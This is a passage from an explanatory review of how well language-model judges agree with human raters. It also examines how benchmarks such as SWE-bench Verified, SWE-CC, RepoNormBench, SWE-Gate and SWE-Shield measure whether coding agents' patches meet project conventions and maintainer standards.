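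The data are too thin to conclude that judges are good at spotting wordiness and bad at spotting dullness. The verbosity ratings all come from the 52 recipes, and the engagingness ratings come from two chat datasets with 60 items each. GPT-4o did poorly on those chat datasets in general, so its poor results on engagingness may be due as much to the conversations as to the property itself.

On graded datasets, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this speculative. The non-experts may also have had easier tasks, since they mostly rated everyday replies and news summaries, while experts rated translations, chains of reasoning and chatbot conversations. One part of DICES has safety labels from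 both groups for the same conversations, and there GPT-4o's agreement was about equally poor with experts (−0.20) and crowdworkers (−0.22).

This pattern appears to contradict Narayanan, whose judge matched SummEval's experts and had almost no correlation with its crowdworkers, but both findings can be right. Narayanan kept the summaries the same and changed only the panel, which better isolates the effect of the raters, but tested only one pair of panels. JUDGE-BENCH covers many more raters and tasks, but both change together, so their effects are harder to separate. Narayanan also cites a precedent from machine translation. Freitag and colleagues (2021) found that professionals and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that some automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals. These results don't support a general rule that judges resemble either experts or non-experts.

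Finally, all the models agreed better with people on human-written text than on machine-written text, whether they were assigning categories or grades. Bavaresco and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Again, the tasks also differ: the human-written items include grammar examples and telephone conversations, and the machine-written ones include translations and summaries.

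*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, allows a fairer comparison of human-written and machine-written text because people and models answered the same kind of question. It tested whether a judge could replace individual human reviewers. The judge passed on human-written solutions, where it met the standard for 60% of the reviewers, but failed on machine-written solutions, where it met the standard for none. The samples were small, with 30 human-written solutions, but the result is consistent with JUDGE-BENCH. It is a problem for most teams, because they want a judge for machine-written text.

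### Newer judges

The JUDGE-BENCH results describe models from 2024 that newer ones have superseded. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used the 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, where one reply is already marked as better. (JudgeBench and JUDGE-BENCH are unrelated.) The table gives kappas for five of the judges.

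| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

In less than two years, judges became far better at recognising correct answers, while their agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench, already near the human ceiling, hardly changed. The earlier judges probably couldn't solve many JudgeBench problems, so more capable models should help most when the answer is hard to work out.

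The JudgeBench figures may understate what the newer models can do. Norman and colleagues turned off or shortened the built-in reasoning of most models that have it to keep the comparison fair, and reasoning should help on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems.

Exact agreement was higher than kappa by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues explain the differences by how the labels are distributed, but there is a simpler explanation for JudgeBench and RewardBench. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

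pₒ − κ = pₑ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

When the two verdicts are equally common, pₑ is about 0.5, so the gap is about 1 − pₒ, the judge's error rate. The 21 judges were wrong on an average of 21% of JudgeBench pairs and 9% of RewardBench pairs, and these error rates account for most of the gap on each benchmark. On MT-Bench, the treatment of ties makes the gap much larger.

A judge's rank on one benchmark did not reliably predict its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because all 21 judges were within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so a small difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they were spread over 60 points. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks.

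Consistency also depended on the task. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, verdicts changed for an average of 10% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, where they changed about 2% of verdicts, compared with nearly 4% on MT-Bench. Answer order seems more likely to affect a judge's verdict when the judge can't identify the right answer, and these two models usually could.

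Bias towards one position also varied between models from the same company. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position about 62% of the time, even though its self-agreement across repeated runs was 0.988. The preference for longer answers had nearly disappeared, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. Norman and colleagues warn that this result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring length.

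### Grading against a reference answer

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges on a narrower task, scoring 1,994 answers to questions about documents, including technical support pages, company reports and PDFs with charts. Many of the answers came from systems that retrieve relevant passages and then write a reply from them. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge did the same task twice, with the answer and the reference in a different order each time, and the study averaged the two scores.

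The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801, and many judges came close. Thirty-six of the 54 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Han and colleagues then compared each judge's kappa with the kappas between human annotators, using

z = (κ of the judge − mean human κ) / standard deviation of the human κ

They called a judge "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. The top tier had 27 judges, of which 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

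The top tier is a reasonable shortlist, but the division within it is too fragile to be a basis for choosing between two judges. Three annotators make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Bagel 34B, with a kappa of 0.804, counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counts as human-like.

Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from April 2024, had the highest kappa, at 0.813. GPT-4o had 0.728 and missed the top tier. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, however, Mixtral 8x22B came last of 21 on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.27. It probably did better here because a judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts agree, without solving the problem itself. Mixtral may also have had an advantage because it was one of the four models that wrote the answers being graded.

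These questions depend heavily on context, since nobody could grade an answer about a company's earnings from the question alone. The judges did well because a person had already found the relevant fact and put it in the reference answer. A judge that receives the documents instead has to find and weigh the evidence itself. Another benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, measures this harder task.

### Comments from code reviewers

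Some of the same variation appears when a single judge grades a single kind of text. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 176,613 comments that programmers had written while reviewing one another's code. The judge received each comment with the code change it referred to. It first wrote its own comment on the change, then labelled the real one by type (such as a bug fix or documentation), nature (such as a request for action or for clarification) and civility. It also scored the real comment from 1 to 10 for relevance, conciseness and clarity.

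To check the judge, two of the researchers graded 100 randomly chosen comments and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table compares the judge with their agreed labels.

| | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nature | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Conciseness | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Clarity | 0.64 | 0.97 |

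The weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones, is

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

where oᵢⱼ is the share of comments that people scored i and the judge scored j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of points on the scale. On a 10-point scale, a miss by one point has a weight of 1/81 and a miss by nine points has a weight of 1. The jump from 0.64 to 0.97 for clarity therefore means that the judge often differed from the researchers by a point or so but rarely by much more.

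A one-point error could still matter here, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues had a comment rewritten if it was uncivil or scored below 7 for clarity or conciseness. For that decision, the plain kappa of 0.64 is the more relevant reason for caution.

The perfect agreement on civility, a kappa of 1.00, may depend on one or two comments. The judge later marked 98.8% of the whole dataset as civil, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one uncivil comment. That gives little idea of how many uncivil comments the judge would miss among 176,613. A better test would include a few dozen comments that people had already identified as uncivil.

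Disagreement between judges is another reason for caution about the weighted figures. Two other models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-nano, scored 1,668 of the comments with the same prompt. Their rank correlations with the first judge were about 0.6 for relevance, 0.5 for clarity and only 0.33 to 0.34 for conciseness. These comments came from a selected subset, and if most were of similar quality, that would lower the correlations. Even so, if all three judges graded almost exactly as people do, they should have agreed more closely.

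### Subjectivity, expertise and outside information

Tasks can be hard to grade for largely unrelated reasons, so the results don't fit on a single scale from easy to hard with context-dependent work at the hard end. A rater can judge whether a chat reply is engaging from the conversation alone, though the judgment is subjective. People who know Django's rule about `assertIs` can easily agree that a patch breaks it, but a rater who doesn't know the rule can't learn it from the patch.

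A team can find out why a task is hard to grade by changing one thing at a time. If well-informed raters disagree when they all have the same material, the task is subjective. If specialists agree with one another but not with non-specialists who have the same material, the task requires expertise. If the right verdict changes with the context, the task depends on outside information.

Subjectivity lowers agreement among human graders, and it can also hide how model judges differ from people. Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 model judges grade essays from the Thai bar exam. In the 10 cases where the marking rubric settled the grade, all 29 gave similar scores. In the other five, the essay reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive statute, which the rubric didn't address.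 Two examiners gave these essays 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the model judges took the stricter view. Choosing the model judge that agrees best with the panel would therefore remove a defensible reading of the law from the grading without anyone deciding to do so.

Agreement between model judges is no substitute for agreement with people in such cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, measured agreement on how comprehensive an analysis was. Three model judges had an alpha of 0.41 with one another and three people had only 0.09, but each model's correlation with the human consensus was between 0.16 and 0.33. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which re-examined model judges of code summaries and commit messages, found that combining raters' judgments into a single label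 often makes the models seem to match or surpass people when the raters disagree.

A clear target can reduce subjectivity. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared agreement on three tasks and found that it was highest, for both people and the judge, on image generation, the only task with an external target to compare results against. This information from outside the output made grading easier because the raters had it in front of them.

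Tasks that require expertise don't always produce low agreement. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years of experience checked whether reports met specific rubric criteria, across 4,052 items. The analysts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.622, and three language models agreed with the analysts at 0.694. The analysts' knowledge mattered, but splitting the grading into specific criteria probably made much of that knowledge easier to apply. The results are therefore better evidence about checking criteria than about judging, as an expert would, what makes a financial report good.

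Judges can also be unreliable on generic properties. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval summaries. On 320 of them, the judges' alphas with the experts were between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. The judges agreed with the experts more on consistency, a context-dependent property that has to be checked against the article, than on fluency, which can be judged from the summary alone.

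The prompt may partly explain the low alpha. It required text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. A judge that deducted points from all of them for missing capitals would have a low alpha even if it ranked them sensibly, because alpha also falls when one rater scores more harshly than another.

Haldar and colleagues found signs that the judges' internal activity contained more information about quality than their scores reflected. They trained a simple classifier to predict the expert ratings from the models' internal activity just before each score, and its alpha for fluency was about 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. The classifier learned from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, which the judges never saw, so some of the improvement may come from learning the experts' scale. Either way, the judges' poor agreement with the experts on fluency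 didn't come from a lack of information about the summaries.

Missing information causes a different kind of error. One of the code review comments that Ben Sghaier and colleagues discarded as irrelevant reads, in full, "Same here etc :)". The low score was fair given that the judge saw only the comment and the code change. The score was also useful for their purpose, since a model can't learn much from such a comment. But the programmer who received it had probably read the reviewer's previous remark and knew what to fix. A judge would need to see that remark too to decide whether this was a good review comment.

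## What a codebase requires beyond working code

When a patch passes a project's tests, a reviewer must still decide whether it belongs in the codebase. The tests may have missed a bug, or the patch may lack something the project expects with every change, such as documentation or a changelog entry. In *Research Update* (2025), a small study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewers checked each patch's main function, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general code quality. They counted a patch as ready to merge only if it had no serious fault in any of these.

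### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026 METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. A coding agent receives the report and the codebase, and an automated grader runs tests on the agent's patch. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 pull requests for 95 of the problems. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 had written these pull requests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch they reviewed.

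The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' test-based scores, after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This seems reasonable, because when maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs, even though they had passed the tests. Others broke unrelated code. Others worked but had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic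 models.

The automated grader in this study was a test suite, not a language model. The 24-point gap therefore measures what tests miss, and the gap for a model-based judge could be larger or smaller.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on each pull request. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

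### How consistent the maintainers were

To measure the maintainers' consistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

Without this adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems on average and that the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

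The adjustment treats every rejection of a merged patch as a mistake, and it assumes that maintainers make this mistake equally often on good AI-written patches. It also assumes that they never accept a bad one. Suppose a share a of the test-passing patches is truly acceptable, and maintainers accept a share t of the acceptable patches and a share f of the others. They then accept a share

t·a + f·(1 − a)

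of all test-passing patches. The observed share was about 39%. With t = 0.68 and f = 0, a is 58%. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, a falls to 51%.

The existence of a gap is well supported, but its exact size is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 patches. The baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

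Some of the rejected human patches may have had real faults, and some projects may have raised their standards since merging them. The maintainers still thought most of these patches were close to ready, rating them 90% of the way to mergeable on average and about 85% of them at 80% or higher. So the maintainers seem to have disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions mainly about whether the remaining flaws should block a merge.

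Because accept-or-reject decisions vary this much, ratings of progress may be a more consistent target for a judge. When METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer rated it above 80%, the models still scored about half as well as they did on tests, so strictness about final details doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Turning written rules into programs

METR's maintainers gave broad reasons for their decisions. For SWE-CC, Dang and colleagues instead extracted 1,759 individual rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check.

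They then had four models, each in two agent frameworks, complete the 500 tasks as full contributions, with commits and a pull request description. They told the agents where to find the documentation and to read it. The last column of the table averages the results from the two frameworks.

| Category | Rules | Example | Applicable rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 224 | Describe every public function in the code | 62% |
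| Language and framework style | 163 | Do not raise Python's most general error type | 84% |
| Tests | 160 | Start or end test file names in a set way | 69% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | Keep data files under about 100 kB | 72% |
| Pull request and release details | 57 | Add a changelog entry | 38% |
| Commits | 40 | Keep the first line to 71 characters | 62% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | Disclose any AI tools used | 18% |
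| Code quality | 35 | Pass the named formatting checks | 41% |

Only 12 of the 823 rules, or 1.5%, had a similar rule in another project. Dang and colleagues counted two rules as similar if at least 60% of the distinct content words in the pair appeared in both. Two projects could word the same requirement differently, so the real overlap is probably larger. Even so, one project's rulebook may not work for judging code in another.

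Overall, agents violated 43.1% of the applicable rules that the checkers could grade. The published counts and rates imply that about 39% of these violations were of rules on AI-assisted contributions, which apply to nearly every task, and that agents broke about 33% of the other rules. Some of the AI rules require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do. The 33% figure is a better measure of the quality of the work itself, though 43.1% is a fair measure of compliance with the projects' rules.

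Among the contributions that passed the tests, 50.3% of violations were visible only in the record of the agent's actions. One example is committing work without first running the test suite.

Each rule became a short program called a checker. Its precondition finds the items the rule applies to, and its post-condition decides whether each item complies. For example, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the precondition selects every commit the agent made and the post-condition checks the length of each first line. If there are no commits, the checker records the rule as not applicable, so an agent gets no credit for a rule it never had to follow.

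Claude Opus 5 wrote the checkers and tested them on invented cases, usually one that complied, one that didn't and one to which the rule didn't apply. Only 294 checkers test exactly whether their rule was followed, while the other 529 look for a visible sign of compliance. For example, the checker for Django's past-tense rule accepts a commit message if its leading verb ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human reading on 3,647 of 3,661 messages. Most of the errors came from messages that began with Django's "Fixed" and an issue number but continued in the imperative.

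Two experienced software engineers independently reviewed 150 of the checkers. They accepted 87.2% on average, after weighting for the number of rules in each project, and agreed on 94% of verdicts (κ = 0.72). Dang and colleagues did not correct or remove any checkers afterwards, so about one in eight may apply its rule wrongly. The most common fault was an overly broad precondition, which could count unrelated work as a violation. These faults probably don't change the overall findings, because using only the exact checkers changed compliance rates by at most 4.7 points.

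The engineers were not maintainers of these projects. Their review is good evidence that most checkers match the written rules, but it can't show that maintainers would enforce those rules the same way.

### Conventions in source code and tests

Documentation contains only some of a project's conventions. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also draws on configuration files, source code and tests. Its benchmark, RepoNormBench, has 160 norms (requirements, recommendations and established habits) and 121 coding tasks from six fairly small Python projects.

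One of the projects is Jinja, a tool for filling web page templates with data. Its contribution guide requires a changelog entry with each code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a Jinja function, wrote tests and updated the function's description. The patch passed all 171 functional checks but had no changelog entry.

A harder norm to find comes from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process. Some text contains surrogates, codes that each represent half of a character and are invalid alone. Tiktoken's existing function repairs such text if the encoder rejects it, and a comment in the code explains why. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks, it sent the chunks to the encoder without this repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks. To notice the fault, a judge would have to read the existing function and realise that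 the new code needs the same repair.

A judge can also infer the wrong norm from code. In Jinja, filters are functions that transform data in a template. Filters that select an item from a list, such as `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. For an empty list, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns empty text, both deliberately. A judge that looked at only two similar functions, such as `first` and `random`, might conclude that every filter that turns a list into a single value should return "undefined", and reject correct code.

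He, Zhang and colleagues built a system called RepoNorm that searches a project for norms, checks them against counterexamples and writes them up as guidance for coding agents. They tested it with three models:

| Share of applicable norms followed | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms, without guidance | 66% | 64% | 58% |
| All norms, with guidance | 73% | 69% | 63% |
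| Contribution norms, without guidance | 34% | 32% | 25% |
| Contribution norms, with guidance | 49% | 43% | 33% |

Most of the improvement from the guidance was in following contribution norms, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, comments, style and type labels. The guidance made little difference to norms about how the program should behave, because agents already followed 88% to 96% of them. The share of patches that passed the functional tests rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but these gains were not statistically significant. Even with guidance, only 10 of the best model's 121 patches passed the tests and followed every applicable norm.

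The guidance was also incomplete. It fully covered only 35 of the benchmark's 160 norms, so the results probably understate the effect a complete set of norms could have.

GPT-6-Astra, a language model, judged a sample of 300 norms that RepoNorm had found and approved 258 as accurate. Two people then checked 140 norms without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 126, and the model gave the same verdict on 114 of those, or 90%. This is encouraging for model-based judges, but the 90% excludes the 14 norms on which the people disagreed, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

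The benchmark's automated checks caught 302 of 341 patches with deliberate violations. The 39 they missed all had misleading documentation. The checks could detect that the documentation had changed, but not whether the new text was true.

### Requirements from past reviews

Sometimes nobody writes a requirement down until a reviewer objects to a patch. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, added a working feature that changed a format other programs relied on. A reviewer asked for a new parameter instead, so that those programs would keep working.

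He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, turned comments like this one into tests. They used language models to extract explicit requests from reviews of merged pull requests, and kept only those that a test could check independently of the bug fix. They planted bugs in 75 Python projects and wrote two sets of tests for each task, one for the bug and one for the reviewer's requirement. Each of the 303 tasks comes with one patch that fixes the bug but violates the requirement, and another that fixes the bug and meets the requirement. The two patches confirm that the requirement is separate from the fix and can be met.

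Four models produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement even though the agents' instructions included it. Stating the requirement did help. GPT-5.5 met it in 70.5% of its working patches when the instructions included it, compared with 54.6% when they didn't.

To build SWE-Gate, He, Wang and colleagues removed requests about naming, formatting and documentation, and moved requirements from one project to another. SWE-Gate is therefore better evidence about whether agents can follow a specific technical requirement than about whether they can learn a project's own conventions.

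Some review comments concern design choices that are hard to test. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model-based judge for these. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 495 problem reports from six projects to 1,787 design constraints found in past reviews. One constraint is that Django's file-locking function should catch only the error for a file that is already locked. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, which could hide other failures.

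The judge consists of three language models. Each receives the problem report, the patch and the design options that reviewers discussed. Each model labels the constraint neutral if it isn't relevant to the patch, and otherwise satisfied or violated. The final label is the one that at least two models choose, or neutral if all three differ.

At least two of the three models agreed in 95.25% of cases, which Yu and colleagues present as a sign of strong consistency. But if three judges each picked one of three labels at random, at least two would agree about 78% of the time. The 95.25% figure also doesn't measure whether the labels are right.

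To test that, two experienced developers assessed the judge's verdicts on 318 randomly chosen patches. Their assessments matched the judge's 80.8% of the time. The reported kappa of 0.79 can't describe the same comparison. Two raters who use three labels in similar proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so 80.8% raw agreement would give a kappa of at most about 0.71. The 0.79 may be a mistake or may measure something else, such as agreement between the two developers.

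The developers also seem to have reviewed the judge's verdicts instead of labelling the patches independently, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. There is no breakdown of the errors into false acceptances and false rejections. This validation is enough to support broad claims about how often agents break design constraints, but a project should want more evidence before letting the judge block individual patches.

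On the SWE-bench Verified tasks, agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was no higher than 0.12 for any agent. Random errors by the judge would make a real relationship look weaker, but an error rate of about 19% would be unlikely to hide a strong one.

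Test results are an imperfect standard even for whether code works. Four of the six projects come from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of its tests reject valid solutions because they check for details that the task didn't specify, while others accept incomplete fixes.

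### Four ways to know a convention

Conventions differ in where someone can find them and how much interpretation they need. This suggests four categories:

| How people can know the convention | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It is written and mechanically checkable | SymPy's 71-character limit | Run a short program |
| It is written but needs judgement | Jinja's request to update relevant documentation | Read the rule, the patch and the documentation |
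| It is unwritten but visible in the code | Tiktoken's repair of surrogates | Compare the patch with related code |
| Only the maintainers know it | Whether the project wants a new feature | Ask them |

An ordinary program is usually better than a model for checking written rules that can be checked mechanically, because it takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. Django's `assertIs` rule is mostly of this kind, since a program can search new tests for `assertTrue`. A model can still help by finding the rules and writing the checkers, as one did for SWE-CC.

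A model-based judge is more useful when applying a written rule requires judgement. Astropy, an astronomy project, uses "astropy" for its software package and "Astropy" for the project. The SWE-CC checker accepts either spelling because it can't distinguish the two meanings in a sentence, but a language model often could. Dang and colleagues left out rules that can't be stated without words such as "reasonably" or "appropriate", so their results provide little evidence of how well agents follow such rules.

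A judge has to explore the codebase to learn its unwritten conventions. In its audit, OpenAI gave investigator agents access to each project because nearby code and existing conventions can often clarify an unclear task. It is hard to tell whether a pattern is a convention or a coincidence, as with Jinja's filters.

A convention can also move from one category to another. When a reviewer explains an objection, they put into writing what only the maintainers knew, and SWE-Gate and SWE-Shield rely on these explanations. Developers also write instructions directly for coding agents. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied 401 public projects with rule files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The files included style rules and project descriptions, but also notes on recent changes, such as a software package the project no longer needed. Such information is often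 hard to work out from the code.

Some decisions still depend on information that isn't in the project's files. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents. Problems in the code accounted for 22% of the rejections. In another 4%, the maintainers didn't want the feature or thought the changes were excessive. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes rejections in which the agent needed private data or files from another repository. A judge with access only to the project would have lacked that information too.

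Maintainers often don't record why they reject a pull request. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found no explanation for 38.8% of rejections. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work, most of which were closed without comment.

This makes past merge decisions risky as reference labels. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3% of the rejected fixes had simply been inactive for a long time, and for another 5.9%, a different pull request for the same problem had usually been chosen instead. If a judge approved one of these patches, scoring it against the merge record would count the approval as a false acceptance, even if nothing was wrong with the code.

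## When the judge cannot see what decides the grade

Maintainers sometimes close a pull request because another fix for the same bug has already been merged, and nothing in the patch shows this. A judge that sees only the patch will get some of these cases wrong, however capable it is. Its lowest possible error rate depends on how often patches that look the same to it should get different verdicts.

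### The best accuracy a view allows

Let x be everything the judge sees for an item, and let y be the right verdict, pass or fail. The judge can't treat two items with the same x differently, except by chance. Suppose it passes such items with probability q. Its accuracy on them is

q · P(y = pass | x) + (1 − q) · P(y = fail | x)

where P(y = pass | x) is the share of items with this view that ought to pass. This is a weighted average of two shares, so it can't exceed the larger one. The judge reaches that maximum by always giving the more common verdict. Averaging over all the views gives the highest accuracy that any judge can expect:

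best accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · max(P(y = pass | x), P(y = fail | x))

Real judges usually do worse, because they don't know these shares. Training can bring a model closer to the limit but not past it, since what the model learned is the same for every item. Ten judges given the same information have the same limit as one. On a small test set, a judge can still beat the limit by luck.

### Issue numbers in commit messages

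Dang and colleagues found two real projects with conflicting rules for commit messages. Django requires an issue number, which identifies a bug report or request, while Flask, another Python toolkit for building websites, prohibits one.

Suppose a judge has to apply this rule to messages that contain a number. Half are for Django and should pass, and half are for Flask and should fail, but the judge can't tell which project a message is for. Any message it sees is equally likely to deserve a pass or a fail, so no judge can expect to beat 50%. Telling the judge the project and its rule would raise the limit to 100%.

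Real messages contain clues to their project, such as Django's use of the past tense. If the wording pointed to the right project 80% of the time, the limit would be 80%.

Like raw agreement, this limit can be high simply because one verdict is common, as it would be if nine in ten of the numbered messages came from Django. Balanced accuracy has its own limit, which doesn't have this weakness:

best balanced accuracy = ½ Σₓ max(P(x | y = pass), P(x | y = fail))

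Here P(x | y = pass) is the share of acceptable items that look like x. If acceptable and unacceptable messages look alike, the two distributions are identical and the limit is 0.50, whatever the mix of projects.

Besides the name of the project, a judge may need to know whether there is a ticket and whether the commit resolves it. Under the guidelines in Django's *Committing code*, a commit message should include "Fixed" and the ticket number if the commit closes a ticket, and "Refs" and the number if it only refers to one. The wording matters because Django's ticket tracker automatically closes the tickets in "Fixed" messages.

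The correct grade can also depend on the date. In its contribution guide for version 1.1, Flask told contributors to include a string like "Fixes #123" in the commit message. By April 2024, it was asking for the string in the pull request description instead. A judge that relied on the older guide would pass commit messages that break the current rule.

### How much the judge needs to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives a condition for an adequate view of a project: two situations may look the same to the judge only if they call for the same verdict on every possible output. A view can meet this condition without containing everything about the project. To check an issue number, for example, the judge needs the rule and the state of the ticket, but not Flask's source code.

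If the judge's view hides a difference that affects the correct verdict, no later step can recover it from that view alone. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Longer reasoning or a second judge won't help unless it brings in new evidence.

The rules that Dang and colleagues collected suggest what a judge of patches would need. A checker can decide 684 of the 823 rules from the final files or the commit message. Another 66 require comparing the code before and after the change. For example, a test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The remaining 73 rules require a record of what the agent did.

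These checkers give no verdict when the evidence for a rule is missing. For the code quality rules, they could grade only 27% of the applicable cases, mostly because the rest required a type checker or a test run in the project's full environment. A judge that has to answer "pass" or "fail" would have to guess in such cases.

The limit is much harder to calculate for whole patches than for issue numbers. Two real patches almost never look exactly alike, so nobody can count how often identical patches deserve different verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that three judges without the relevant context had balanced accuracies within 0.022 of one another, but cautions that such similar scores don't establish a limit.

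### Calibrating a judge at Meta

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) study the problem more indirectly. They work at Meta, where coding agents write many changes that no test can verify. Their system rewrites a judge's prompt so that the judge's verdicts match outcomes the company already records, such as whether a patch passed its tests or someone merged it.

In each round, the judge grades a set of training patches with the current prompt. When a verdict doesn't match the recorded outcome, a language model reads the judge's reasoning and proposes changes to the prompt. Each new reason to fail a patch must come with a reason to pass one, which keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. The process runs for up to five rounds and uses a separate set of patches to choose which version of the prompt to keep.

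Shahidi and colleagues first tried this with outcomes they could trust. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 579 coding tasks based on changes already merged into a large company codebase. Of the 417 patches that weren't empty, 353 passed the tests and 64 failed. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each patch with the merged change (the reference patch) without seeing the tests.

One version of the judge scored five weighted checks and passed patches above a certain mark. These are its average results on 85 held-out tasks, of which 13 were failures:

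| | Failures caught | Good patches passed | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Original prompt, pass mark tuned on training data | 69% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Calibrated prompt | 64% | 95% | 0.60 |

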